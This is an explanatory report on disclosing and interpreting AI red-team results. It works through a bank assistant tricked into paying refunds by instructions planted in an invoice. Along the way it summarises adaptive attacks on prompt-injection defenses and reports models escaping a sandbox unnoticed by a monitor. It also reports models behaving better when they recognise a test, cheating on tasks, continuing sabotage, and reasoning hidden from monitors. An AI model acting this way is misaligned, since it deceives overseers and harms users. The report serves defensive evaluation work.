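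| Notice | The model's supplier and others who may have the flaw | What goes wrong, in which version, how to reproduce it, and when the finder plans to publish | The bank's unrelated findings and internal systems | Once the testers confirm the flaw |
| Public statement | Customers, journalists, researchers | Who tested what, the serious findings in general terms, what is still unfixed and what nobody tested | Attack text, test messages the bank wants to reuse | After a fix or a temporary safeguard, or when the agreed period ends |

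*What information should AI evaluators share?*, a guide from Canada's industry ministry (ISED), also recommends different levels of detail for the public, trusted bodies such as governments, and the system's owner. Its list of audiences leaves out other companies whose products have the same flaw, which is a serious gap because thousands of products may run on one model.

A flaw calls for a notice only if others may share it. If the bank's engineers forgot to make the refund tool check for a matching charge, no other company has that flaw. But if the model obeys instructions hidden in an invoice, anyone who uses it to read documents may have the same problem.

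### Coordinated disclosure, step by step

Security researchers have a routine for such notices, called coordinated vulnerability disclosure. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University has helped run it since 1988, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, explain. A typical case goes like this:

1. The finder reports the flaw privately to the product's owner or to a coordinator such as CERT/CC.
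2. The recipient reproduces the flaw and judges how serious it is.
3. The owner or the coordinator works out who else is affected and tells them.
4. Everyone agrees to keep quiet for a limited period, usually a few months.
5. The affected companies repair their products.
6. The coordinator publishes an advisory, often with a CVE number (an entry in a public catalog of specific flaws), and the finder is free to publish too.

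The time limit stops an owner from burying the flaw, and the silence keeps criminals from using it before the repair.

Developers can fix reported flaws in AI products quickly. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found two flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent that could, under certain conditions, let an attacker control a user's session remotely and impersonate the user. OpenAI fixed them within one business day, according to Burges Salmon, a law firm. CAISI had combined ordinary software flaws with an attack on the agent, so the fix probably involved repairing ordinary code.

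### Why AI strains the routine

#### No patch

Step five assumes that a repair exists, but prompt injection has no general one, so the period of silence has no natural end. For flaws like this, Sinha and colleagues suggest longer timelines and coordination among more parties, especially when developers have released a model for anyone to download and can't recall it.

Google doesn't think disclosure programs suit jailbreaks because, in a passage Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote, it says fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that defenders can sometimes block a whole family of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Both claims can be true, since blocking a known family doesn't make a model robust against the next one. A company still has to hear about a family before it can block it.

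#### Many suppliers

Someone who finds a flaw in one model often can't tell which other developers' models share it, or how to reach those developers. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and drew on consultations with 49 experts. The reporting forms had between 7 and 53 fields, and only three systems accepted anonymous reports. The paper found little evidence that AI developers pass reports on to competitors. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined 264 companies and found that 36% offered no channel for reporting flaws and only 18% explicitly mentioned AI-related risks.

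Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know the model, its version, how the user reached it, and the user's location, because laws differ from place to place. Most forms collect only the model's name. A report that "the bank's chatbot leaked a statement" would be nearly useless to the model's developer.

FLARE-AI, the tool that Longpre and colleagues built, has six required questions and produces one report that a finder can send to several organizations. This would save the finder a lot of work, since Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026), in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, estimate that reporting one flaw to a dozen organizations can take a day or more. If a report reaches CERT/CC, its experts review the flaw, arrange disclosure among the affected companies if warranted, and can issue a CVE number, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers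 Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*. But at its release in July 2026, FLARE-AI was a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organizations.

Reporting a flaw to more recipients increases the risk that it leaks. Longpre and colleagues accept that a central store of unpatched flaws would attract attackers, and their tool keeps no copies.

#### Harm without an attacker

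If the assistant gives worse advice to customers who write in imperfect English, there is no attacker to hide the problem from. Keeping it secret would protect only the bank's reputation, while a warning could help customers that day. Longpre and colleagues therefore use "flaw" for any behavior that lets a system violate a stated or implied policy on safety, security or other unwanted effects. But many existing reporting channels accept only security vulnerabilities.

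#### Confidentiality agreements

Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that the OpenAI and Anthropic bounties for jailbreaks related to weapons of mass destruction require participants to accept a confidentiality agreement. Anthropic's agreement covers even flaws the company has already fixed, unless the company expressly consents to disclosure. It is unclear whether a participant may warn another company whose model has the same flaw.

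Anthropic's newer program for jailbreaks that help with hacking Claude Fable 5 is much better. Anyone can report without such an agreement, tell other affected companies, and publish after coordinating the timing with Anthropic. Gleave runs an organization that tests models, and Barton-Cooper has reported jailbreaks himself, so both would benefit from looser rules. Still, a promise of permanent silence about a flaw that no longer exists is hard to justify on safety grounds.

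### Transluce's policy

Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, dated August 27, 2026, is one of the clearest attempts to adapt the security routine to AI. The nonprofit sorts what it finds into two categories:

- **Security vulnerabilities** are reproducible, clearly undesirable, and useful to malicious people in the near term, and a specific, feasible technical fix exists. Most are conventional security flaws. Transluce adds a small number of severe jailbreaks, such as those that work across many dangerous subjects.
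- **Behavioral flaws** make up most of what Transluce looks for, including flattery, deception, manipulation and harmful replies to people in mental distress.

Transluce generally tells the developer about a security vulnerability before it tells the public. If the system is already in public use, Transluce normally won't wait more than 60 days to go public, unless it agrees on a longer delay with a developer who is making a real effort to fix the problem. It may also alert other developers whose systems could have the same flaw. For a behavioral flaw, it decides case by case whether to give any notice, based on whether a fix exists, whether the developer is likely to make it in time, and whether silence would help or harm the public.

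This works well for the bank in extreme cases. If testers report the refund trick on April 13, the bank has until June 12. If they find that the assistant tells people in debt to stop paying rent, they could reasonably publish at once, because the news helps customers without helping criminals.

The hidden invoice instruction is harder to classify. The bank has a specific fix for its part of the flaw, which is to make the refund tool check the recipient. Nobody knows how to make the model ignore every planted instruction, so the model's part may not count as a security vulnerability under Transluce's definition, even though a thief needs both parts. Transluce also treats the lack of a fix as a possible reason not to give notice, while Sinha and colleagues treat it as a reason to allow more time. The best guide is Transluce's question about who gains from silence. Here the testers could describe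 the general danger publicly right away and withhold the instruction's wording until the bank fixes the tool.

The policy allows five exceptions. Transluce may:

- withhold details that would mainly help malicious people, such as instructions for making weapons;
- keep some attack text secret so that it can check later whether a fix works;
- skip the notice if a developer offers no reasonable disclosure policy with a safe harbor, or has a pattern of retaliating against researchers;
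- follow a binding agreement that conflicts with the policy;
- remove sensitive personal information.

Skipping the notice protects testers from legal threats, but it also puts the developer's users at risk. The exception for binding agreements is the broadest. A developer that grants Transluce special access could use the contract to rule out the 60-day limit, in which case Transluce promises only a good-faith effort to follow the spirit of its policy. Readers of Transluce's evaluations should check for such an agreement.

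### A flaw that came back

In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues reported a type of prompt that made ChatGPT abandon its conversational style and reproduce text it had memorized in training. They recovered more than 10,000 examples with $200 worth of queries. They discovered the flaw on July 11, told OpenAI on August 30 and waited 90 days before publishing.

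In early August, before Nasr and colleagues had told OpenAI about the trick, other people found it independently, and at least one posted about it. The method was therefore already partly public when the official period of silence began. These other people didn't realize that the output was training data. Nasr and colleagues didn't either at first, which may explain part of the 50-day delay.

Nasr and colleagues believed at the time that the attack did not work on any other commercial model they had tested. Sinha and colleagues think better coordination might have kept the flaw out of the models that Google released after OpenAI's patch. That seems doubtful, because seven of the ten researchers who found the flaw listed Google DeepMind as an affiliation, so Google could have learned about it without a notice.

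*Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's technical report on that family of models, describes testing for the flaw with 3,750 prompts of this kind. The models abandoned their normal behavior about 59% of the time, but only about 0.2% of the resulting text matched training data, and much of that was standard code or web content. Companies that receive a notice should therefore measure the flaw on their own systems, and again on each new model, instead of copying someone else's severity rating.

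*Extracting books from production language models* (2026) reports that researchers could still extract copyrighted text from commercial models in 2025 despite the models' safeguards. They, too, notified the companies and waited 90 days before publishing.

#### Classes and instances

Sinha and colleagues recommend one record for a general weakness and a separate record for each working attack, which makes such a history easier to follow. Security teams already use two similar catalogs. CWE lists types of weakness, such as a program's failure to check its input, and CVE lists flaws in particular products.

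The bank could open a class called "the assistant obeys instructions in documents" and mark it as having no known fix. It would list the instance "an invoice redirected a fee refund" under that class, and could close the instance once the tool checks recipients and a retest confirms it. Deadlines would apply to the instance, and closing it wouldn't justify claiming that the bank had solved prompt injection.

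The bank still has to decide whether 30 rewordings of one trick are one instance or 30. A practical rule is to count two attacks as one if the same fix stops both. Otherwise the bank can make its record look worse, or its repairs look more impressive, by counting differently.

### What a credible report contains

*Audit Cards* (2025) says the lack of reporting standards is a barrier to transparency and proposes a standard card that gives the context of an AI evaluation. ISED's guide sets a minimum of five things to report: the purpose, the method, the system and its settings, the limits and uncertainty of the results, and any conflicts of interest. Readers of a red-team report also want to know how hard the testers tried and what the system's owner did afterwards, so the report needs to cover both.

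The specimen below covers the bank's refund tests, with invented figures.

| Item | Specimen entry | Why a reader needs it |
|---|---|---|
| System and settings | Assistant release 4.2, model version of February 3, system prompt 17, filters on, $20 refund cap. A copy of the live app, without its fraud alarm. | A later release may behave differently. |
| Threat model | A customer who lies to get money. An outsider who plants text in a customer's documents. | The results cover only these people. |
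| Instructions | "Obtain refunds that are not owed." Full brief attached, including two worked examples. | Different instructions can change the success rate. |
| Access | Chat, 20 dummy accounts, the system prompt and the refund tool's code. No view inside the model. | A thief would have less. |
| Leg-ups | On day four, the bank placed an invoice in a dummy account after its upload scanner had blocked it. | No outsider completed this attack alone. |
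| Effort | Three testers, 60 hours in all, April 6 to 17. | A short search misses more. |
| Testers and conflicts | Two web security specialists from an outside firm and one of the bank's fraud analysts. The firm also sells the bank its login software. | Skills and interests affect what testers find and report. |
| Attempts | Discovery: 412 attempts, nine successes, all logged. Estimation: 200 new messages, five tries each, then the same messages without the false claim. | Successes mean little without the failures. |
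| Scoring | A message succeeds if payment records show a refund without a matching charge. | Others can apply the same rule. |
| Results | 60 of 200 messages (30%, 95% confidence interval 24% to 37%). Without the claim, four of 200. | The interval shows how far chance could have moved the figure. |
| Severity | Testers: high, because the tool has no daily limit. Bank: medium. | Readers can see the disagreement. |
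| Fixes | May 4: new system prompt, and an employee now approves every refund. The tool will check for a matching charge from June 1. | Someone can follow up. |
| Retest | May 6, on the copy without employee approval: 24 of 200 (12%, interval 8% to 17%). Flaw still open. | A fix is only a claim until someone tests it. |
| Limits | English only. No dishonest employees. No test of whether staff would notice an attack. | Nobody should assume these areas are safe. |

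The severity row addresses one of Barton-Cooper and Gleave's complaints, that companies usually rate jailbreaks themselves, by rules they don't publish, and have an interest in low ratings. The bank may disagree with its testers' rating, but it shouldn't replace it with its own.

The public version can be much shorter:

> In April, an outside firm and one of our employees tested whether people could trick our assistant into paying refunds, and found that they could. An employee now approves every refund while we finish the repair, which is due on June 1. We tested in English only and did not test attacks by our own staff. The firm also sells us login software.

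This reveals that the flaw is still open, so the bank must have the employee approvals working before it publishes. A customer would learn more from this than from a certificate that a test took place, even one like the attestation financial authorities issue.

### How a major developer's report compares

AI developers usually release a new model with a system card or technical report that describes the model's tests and risks. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 is more than a year old but useful to compare with the specimen because it covers both the company's own tests and those by outsiders.

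| Item | Google's own tests | Outside testers |
|---|---|---|
| Version | Several versions, depending on the test | One preview, not the version Google finally released |
| Access | Not described in one place | Messages and replies only, with safety filters that testers could turn off |
| Effort | Number of tries for many tests | "A number of weeks", some full-time and some part-time |
| Testers | For some tests, staff separate from the model's developers | Unnamed groups, chosen for their expertise and paid by Google |
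| Results | Many counts and percentages | Short summaries in words |
| Severity | Stated thresholds for dangerous abilities | Google's experts rated the findings, but the report omits the ratings |
| Fixes and retests | Plans for more frequent testing, few specific repairs | No list |

Google deserves credit for publishing some unflattering figures. In tests of planted instructions, the most successful attack of one type made Gemini 2.5 Pro leak sensitive information in 63.8% of 500 scenarios. Google's report also discloses that outsiders didn't test the smaller Flash models.

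Readers of Google's report can't easily tell which results apply to the product people used. According to the text, the conclusions about dangerous abilities apply to versions up to June 17, but the summary table covers versions only up to June 5, and the stealth tests used a preview from March. The outside testers wrote their reports independently, but the public gets only Google's summary of them. The phrase "similar scheming capability to other models" doesn't show how many attempts the testers made or how many succeeded.

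Fortune (2025) reported in April that Gemini 2.5 Pro was already available without a model card, apparently in breach of Google's promises to governments. People deciding whether to use a model at launch can't use a report that comes out months later.

Other developers' practices have similar weaknesses. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, gave OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind a C+ for risk assessment in its Summer 2026 Safety Index. That grade stands for "uneven validity or elicitation" and "little external input". Meta received a D+ and SpaceXAI a D-. These grades cover how companies assess risks as well as what they publish, so they are only a rough guide to the quality of system cards. METR's October 2026 assessment of Anthropic set a better example for outside testing by listing which important evidence METR could and couldn't discuss.

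### What to withhold

There are two good reasons to hold material back. Attack text can help criminals, and published test questions can end up in the training data of later models, which then do well on the test without being any safer. According to ISED's guide, evaluators can reduce the second risk substantially only by withholding a large part of a test set, since developers can generate new training examples from whatever evaluators release.

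Withholding the test messages also prevents outsiders from checking the result. If the bank publishes its 12% but none of the 200 messages, outsiders can't tell how clever the messages were. The bank could instead publish ten of them with the account details removed, describe how the testers wrote the rest, and give the full set to its supervisor or to a second testing firm. It would then keep those ten out of future tests.

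Sharing with a trusted body already happens. According to NIST, CAISI is to receive data from a red-teaming competition it worked on with the security company Gray Swan, including the attack strategies participants submitted. This lets government experts study real attacks without putting them all online. The public then has to trust CAISI, which is a problem if CAISI has a reason to withhold what it learns.

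Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest a fair compromise for confidentiality agreements. Companies could keep harmful outputs and full prompts secret, but researchers could describe their work in general terms after a fix or after an agreed period. The agreed period is essential, because otherwise a company could keep a flaw secret by never repairing it. The company should state what kind of material it has withheld, why, and who has seen it.

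### The exercise the US government didn't publish

In October 2024, about 40 researchers spent two days attacking AI systems at a security conference in Arlington, Virginia. NIST ran the program with Humane Intelligence, an AI safety organization. The targets included Meta's Llama model, a video avatar generator and a security product, according to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, which draws on reporting by *Wired*. The participants found 139 new ways around the systems' safeguards. For example, when they asked in Russian, Marathi, Telugu or Gujarati, Llama gave them information about joining terrorist groups.

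The results were never published. A participant's blog post, *unofficial publication* (2025), confirms that the team wrote a report on the flaws and attacks, and notes the timing, January 2025, when a new administration was about to take office. People familiar with the matter told *Wired* that officials wanted to avoid a conflict with the new administration. NIST and the Commerce Department declined to comment, so the motive remains an allegation. A former NIST employee said that such studies had also been very difficult to publish under President Biden.

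Company representatives attended, so the owners of the tested systems may have learned about the flaws in them. Other developers, whose models might have failed in the same languages, had no report to learn from. The participants also found some categories in NIST's risk framework too vague to use, which every organization relying on that framework needed to know. These findings could have been published without printing any attacks. Without the report, readers can't tell how the team arrived at 139 methods, or whether many of them were the same method worded differently.

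### Registering the plan in advance

Pre-registration makes this kind of silence easier to notice. In *PREP-Eval v1.0*, Carro, Burnell and colleagues propose a protocol for AI evaluations in six phases: goals, design, project plan, data collection, analysis and conclusions. The team files its plan in a time-stamped repository before it collects any data. When it finishes, it adds a final report that explains every departure from the plan. The worked examples include a customer service agent and a red-team search for prompts that make an older model, GPT-3, state falsehoods.

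For the bank's refund test, the plan would specify the 200 messages, the scoring rule and the highest acceptable success rate. If the bank had set that rate at 1%, it couldn't later call 12% acceptable without explaining the change. It also couldn't quietly drop the messages that don't contain the false claim if they succeeded too often.

An open-ended search is harder to register because testers change plans as they go, but they can still register the system, the hours, the harms they will look for and their publication deadline. If a public plan would alert the fraud desk or help criminals, the bank can file it under seal and open it afterwards.

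A company could undermine pre-registration by running the whole test privately and then registering a plan that suits the results. Using an outside tester with a dated contract makes that harder. Registration also can't force anyone to publish, but if NIST had registered its exercise with a promised publication date, outsiders could have seen that the report was overdue without waiting for journalists to find out in August 2025.

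## What a test that finds little or nothing proves

If a red team gets the bank's assistant to issue one undeserved refund, and the payment records confirm it, the flaw exists, however many other attempts failed. If the team gets none, the system may be sound, but the team may also have stopped too early, tried the wrong things or attacked a model that detected that it was being tested. Registering the plan in advance shows what the team promised to do, but a reader still has to work out why the team found nothing.

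### The rule of three

Suppose the bank revises its system prompt again and repeats the refund test with 200 new messages, each sent five times. All 1,000 attempts fail. The true success rate, *p*, could still be above zero, and a calculation gives the highest rate that fits the result reasonably well.

If attempts are independent, the chance that all *n* of them fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

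(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*. So

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 1,000 failed attempts, the upper bound is 0.3%. If the true rate were 0.3% or higher, a test of this size would find nothing at most one time in 20. The probability that the rate is below 0.3% also depends on what the bank knew before the test, so it is not necessarily 95%.

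A thief can keep trying, and by the formula for repeated attempts, an attack that works 0.3% of the time has about a 78% chance of working at least once in 500 tries. The true rate may well be zero, but this test can't show that. The bank would need about 29,200 failed attempts in a row before it could say that 500 tries have less than a 5% chance of success.

If one of the 1,000 attempts had succeeded, the bound would have risen only to about 0.47%. The two results are statistically close, but with one success the bank would know it has a flaw and would have an example to study.

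### When the attempts are alike

In the rule, *n* is the number of independent attempts. The 200 messages weren't independent, because they all made the same false claim that an employee had already approved the refund. The right value of *n* therefore depends on what the reader wants to predict.

| Prediction | Independent trials | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| The average success rate if the team sends the same 200 messages again | 1,000 attempts | 0.3% |
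| The share of new messages making this claim that would work within five tries | 200 messages | 1.5% |
| The share of other tricks that would work | 1 trick | 95% |

The second row counts each message once, because five tries of one message tend to fail for the same reason. The third row treats the whole exercise as one trial of one trick, and its bound of 95% is almost no information. If the bank wants to say something about refund fraud in general, its testers need to try more tricks rather than send more messages with the same one. Even 59 failed tricks would lower the bound only to 5%, and only if the team had drawn them at random from a list of everything thieves might try, which nobody has.

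### Attackers who adapt

An attacker who fails will try another method, which a fixed set of test messages can't do. *The Attacker Moves Second* provides the best evidence of how much this matters. In it, Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defenses. Most of the papers introducing those defenses had reported attack success rates near zero, but they had generally tested with old attacks from a fixed list or with general-purpose automated attacks given little computing power.

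Nasr and colleagues instead adapted their attacks to each defense. Their automated method repeatedly generated attacks, scored the results and kept the promising ones to build on. Two of the defenses wrap untrusted text in extra instructions or markers. Against these, the success rate was as low as 1% for a standard set of old attacks but above 95% for the adaptive attacks. Against another defense, which trains the model on known attacks, the rate rose from 2% to 96%. Of four filters that screen text separately from the model, three let through more than 90% of the adaptive attacks and the fourth let through 71%.

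The original papers reported low figures because they tested old attacks, not because their samples were small. Running ten times as many would have given a more precise estimate of how often old attacks succeed, but not of how often attacks designed to beat the defense would. Nasr and colleagues conclude that the most an evaluation can do is "fail to prove that the defense is broken", after trying as hard as possible to break it.

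The researchers' results don't show that a real thief would do as well. They assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power, and when attacking filters, they gave their program the filter's confidence score, which a bank's customer would never see. They tested whether each defense could be broken at all, not what resources that would take. They still think filters are worth having because filters block unsophisticated attacks. The automated attack beat one defense 76% of the time without knowing how it worked and 95% of the time with full knowledge, which gives an idea of how much inside knowledge adds.

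A clean result from automated tools alone is also weaker evidence than it looks. On a selected set of scenarios, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human contestants collectively succeeded every time, although this compares one program with many people.

Gray Swan's contest to attack AI agents, described in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, shows how easily a short test can miss a flaw. At the contest's overall success rate of about 3%, a team that made 20 attempts would find nothing about half the time. Contestants competed for money and could continue an attack over several turns of a conversation, which is closer to how a real attacker behaves than sending single messages from a list.

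A newer result suggests that an unchanged defense can get weaker as attackers improve. In December 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) warned in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. In one experiment, AISI asked models to escape a simulated sandbox, an environment that limits what a program can reach, while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), a Chinese news report on the research, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped the weakest sandbox without raising an alarm in 45% of attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models.

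The 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused to try, so about 16% of all runs ended in an unnoticed escape. The model was also a pre-release version with its safeguards off, and the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions. Still, testing that monitor against last year's models would have made it look much better than it now is.

### Models that recognize a test

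Everything so far assumes that the system behaves the same way in a test as in use. But a model may behave more carefully if it detects signs of a test, such as a customer called "Test User 7" who has three transactions, all for round sums.

Models now often consider whether they are being tested. Claude Mythos 5.2 did so in 96% of runs in one pre-release test by AISI, 凤凰网科技 reports. A model that considers the question may not conclude that it is being tested, or act differently. In the post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) looks at Anthropic's own audits, in which investigators examine the model's internal workings as well as its replies. A judge found that awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of the transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema complains that Anthropic says little or nothing about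 which way the choices changed, or by how much. Readers need that information to adjust a clean result for test awareness.

Two other attempts to measure the effect produced conflicting results. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task with a tempting way to cheat. Adding one line saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behavior cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% of runs to 7%. The previous version's rate barely changed, from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days and covered one kind of task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

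*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models' decisions in OpenAI's safety tests with similar decisions in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for moved the results substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the stated purpose was right or wrong. That may explain part of the disagreement, since peralice's extra line also hinted at what the benchmark measured.

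A reader can't discount every clean result by a fixed amount. A model that misunderstands the purpose of a test may look worse than it is. Apollo Research (2026) describes a more worrying case, in which a model capable of deception recognizes the test, appears harmless and behaves differently once it is in use.

Evaluators should discount bad behavior in a test less than good behavior. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) studied the AISI incident in which Mythos 5 targeted real people during a security test. The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its justifications were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. The researchers advise evaluators to treat such behavior as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions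 a simulation.

Reading the model's reasoning for signs that it suspects a test helps, but less than it used to. AISI found that GPT-6 Astra could solve, without writing out any steps, math problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best earlier model could solve only six-minute problems. A model that can reason this much without writing it down could recognize a test without mentioning it.

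For the bank, this is probably a smaller problem than adaptive attackers. A model that suspects a test may still fall for a well-written false invoice, but suspicion could easily change how the assistant speaks to someone who claims to be desperate about debt. The bank can give its dummy customers messy transaction histories to make them more realistic. It can also copy AISI, which summarized anonymous tasks from its own staff's real use of a coding assistant and ran them through its test setup. This helps to show whether suspicion comes from the task or the setup. The bank can also run a few hundred conversations with and without a line announcing a test. A large difference would be a reason to distrust the clean result, although a small one wouldn't prove that the model hadn't noticed the test.

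### Results that expire

A bank may change its assistant every month, and each change can invalidate an earlier test result. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, warn that an audit's conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks. They want every finding to state the conditions under which it holds, and to lapse automatically when those conditions change. Auditors would thoroughly assess things that change slowly, such as how a company makes safety decisions, from time to time. A new release or a serious incident would trigger a review, and software would monitor continuously for smaller changes.

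A new model is the change most likely to surprise the bank, because the supplier makes it. In tests for sabotage, AISI found that Anthropic's Mythos Preview continued sabotage at about twice the rate of Opus 4.6, while Opus 4.7 didn't seem to continue it. Results for one model are therefore weak evidence about the next, even from the same company. The bank's contract should require its supplier to announce updates.

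| Change | What may no longer hold | Retest |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier updates the model | Anything the testers learned about how the model responds | The full refund test, and the best attacks from the last search |
| The bank edits the system prompt or a filter | The measured success rate | 200 new messages |
| The assistant gets a new tool or a higher refund limit | The estimate of how much harm one success can do | The worst possible requests, sent straight to the tool |
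| The search function covers a new kind of document | The list of places where outsiders can plant text | Planted instructions in that kind of document |
| Someone publishes a new attack | The belief that the testers tried what thieves would try | Variations on that attack |

The last row applies even if the bank changes nothing. For companies that build the most advanced models, GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessment by outsiders, with detailed reports at least every quarter. If a bank tests once a year but updates its system every month, it relies on an expired result for most of the year.

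### Testing the testers

A clean report would mean much more if readers knew what share of the flaws in a system these testers usually find. The bank can measure this by planting flaws, which software engineers call error seeding. Someone outside the test team takes a copy of the assistant and adds ten flaws, such as a folder open to the wrong customers or a filter that skips attachments. The testers know flaws have been planted but not what they are, and the bank removes them all afterwards.

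Suppose the testers find eight of the ten and nothing else. If the bank had thought there was an even chance of a serious flaw of this sort, it can now do a simple calculation. A flaw that exists would escape this team 20% of the time, so the chance that one remains is

(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 17%

If the team had found only two of the ten, the same clean report would have lowered the chance from 50% to just 44%.

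Ten planted flaws give only a rough estimate of the detection rate. Finding eight of them is compatible with a true rate from about 44% to 97%. The planted flaws are also ones that somebody at the bank could think of, and real flaws may be harder to find. Flaws taken from old versions and from incidents at other companies are better to plant than invented ones.

AI companies' tests need the same kind of check. In November 2026 the evaluator Transluce agreed to spend six weeks inside OpenAI, reviewing how well the company's tests detect deception, manipulation and attempts to game a task's scoring (Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*). One useful finding would be how many known cases of deception those tests would have missed.

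#### A second team

Comparing the findings of two firms, where the second hasn't seen the first's report, gives another estimate of how many flaws both have missed. Suppose the first firm finds 12 distinct flaws and the second finds ten, with six in common. The second firm found half of the flaws the first one found, so it probably found about half of all the flaws, which suggests 20 in total. Together the firms found 16, so about four remain. If they had only two flaws in common, the estimate would be 60 in total, with about 40 still to find. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in much the same way.

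The method assumes that the two firms work independently and that every flaw is equally easy to find. Both firms will probably find the easy ones, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low. The method also requires some findings, so if both firms find nothing, the bank has to rely on their detection rates instead. Two independent firms that each catch 80% of flaws would both miss a given flaw only 4% of the time, but if they share the same tools and habits, the figure could be close to 20%.

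#### Effort

When testers succeed, the time they took is a useful measure of how strong a model's safeguards are. The UK government reports that AISI's testers once needed minutes to find a universal jailbreak, a general way around a model's safety rules, but several hours for a later generation of models. It describes this as a roughly 40-fold improvement, though every system tested could still be bypassed in some way. A team that stopped after half an hour might have wrongly reported that the later models had no universal jailbreak.

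Readers therefore learn more from "three web security specialists found nothing in 60 hours" than from "we found no serious flaws". They still can't tell how long a thief would need, and the figure will become outdated as AI tools reduce the effort an attack takes.

### Evidence from real use

Records from the live assistant cover real customers and any thieves who have turned up, so they don't depend on the testers' imagination. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes a similar mix of fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and auditors who try to make the model misbehave.

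The rule of three also applies here. Suppose the assistant pays 2,000 refunds a day, and each month the bank checks 1,000 randomly chosen refunds against the charges they were meant to reverse. If all 1,000 are correct, the bank can be fairly confident that fewer than 0.3% of refunds, or six a day, are wrong. Independence is a much safer assumption for randomly chosen refunds than for a tester's messages.

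A month with few or no recorded incidents may only mean that no capable thief has tried yet, or that the monitoring doesn't work. The bank can use its own red team to test the monitoring. If testers obtained nine undeserved refunds and the monitoring flagged six, it misses about a third, and the bank should treat its incident figures as undercounts.

### From evidence to a claim

This evidence means little until someone states what it is supposed to show. OpenAI says the most useful reports state which claim the test was designed to examine and give evidence that the result is valid. It distinguishes three kinds of claim: that a model can do something, that a safeguard resists an attack, and that one model does better than another under the same conditions. Stanford HAI suggests asking what someone claims about a system, what they tested, and why the test supports the claim. Apollo Research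 proposes organizing outside evaluations around the developer's own safety claims, which the evaluators would try to verify or falsify.

For the bank, the argument could be short:

> We are 95% confident that, in this release, fewer than 1.5% of new messages falsely claiming an employee's approval would get a refund within five tries. We base this on 200 such messages, none of which worked. We assume that thieves would write messages like ours. This claim lapses if anyone changes the model, the system prompt, the filters or the refund tool, or if a customer gets an undeserved refund this way.

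The third sentence is the weak point, since thieves adapt. The bank could test more kinds of message, but it would do better to make a claim that doesn't depend on what thieves write. If the refund tool rejects every request that lacks a matching charge, an engineer can read the code and test the check directly, which would be more convincing than any number of failed jailbreaks.

In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) placed four advanced models in the role of a coding assistant at an AI lab and found "no confirmed instances" of the models sabotaging safety research. This is a careful description of the result. Saying that these models don't sabotage research would be a much larger claim, and supporting it would require an argument that the scenarios were varied enough and that the models behaved as they would in real work.

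#### How much assurance an audit gives

Assurance is justified confidence that a stated claim is true, based on evidence that others can inspect. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to describe how much assurance an audit of an advanced AI developer provides. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, and their conclusions mainly cover one system. At the higher levels, they assume less and examine the whole company.

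AAL-1 corresponds to the best current practice, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a minimum for all developers of advanced AI. AAL-2, which they recommend as a near-term goal for the leading developers, requires more non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader look at risks across the company. AAL-3 and AAL-4 aren't yet technically or organizationally feasible. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out any significant deception by the company.

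The levels would stop companies from presenting a brief review as a thorough one. But they apply to the audit, and a reader may mistake a high level for a favorable finding about the system. An AAL-2 audit could find that a company's safeguards are poor, a problem that an AAL-1 audit could miss.

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) raises a related objection in its title, and a strong one. It asks how to make the results useful now that leading AI companies have promised access to outside evaluators. Access determines what evaluators can examine, but it doesn't show what they did examine, how well they did it, or whether they would have noticed a problem. For example, a tester could be given the refund tool's full code and never open the file.

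Even so, a failure to find anything can be more informative when evaluators have deeper access. The essay *AI companies aren’t really using external evaluators* argues that evaluators should get somewhat deeper access than users will have, for example to a version without safety filters. If they still can't get dangerous behavior out of the model, users probably can't either. This reasoning works only if the evaluators tried hard, so readers need to know the detection rates and the hours spent as well as the level of access.

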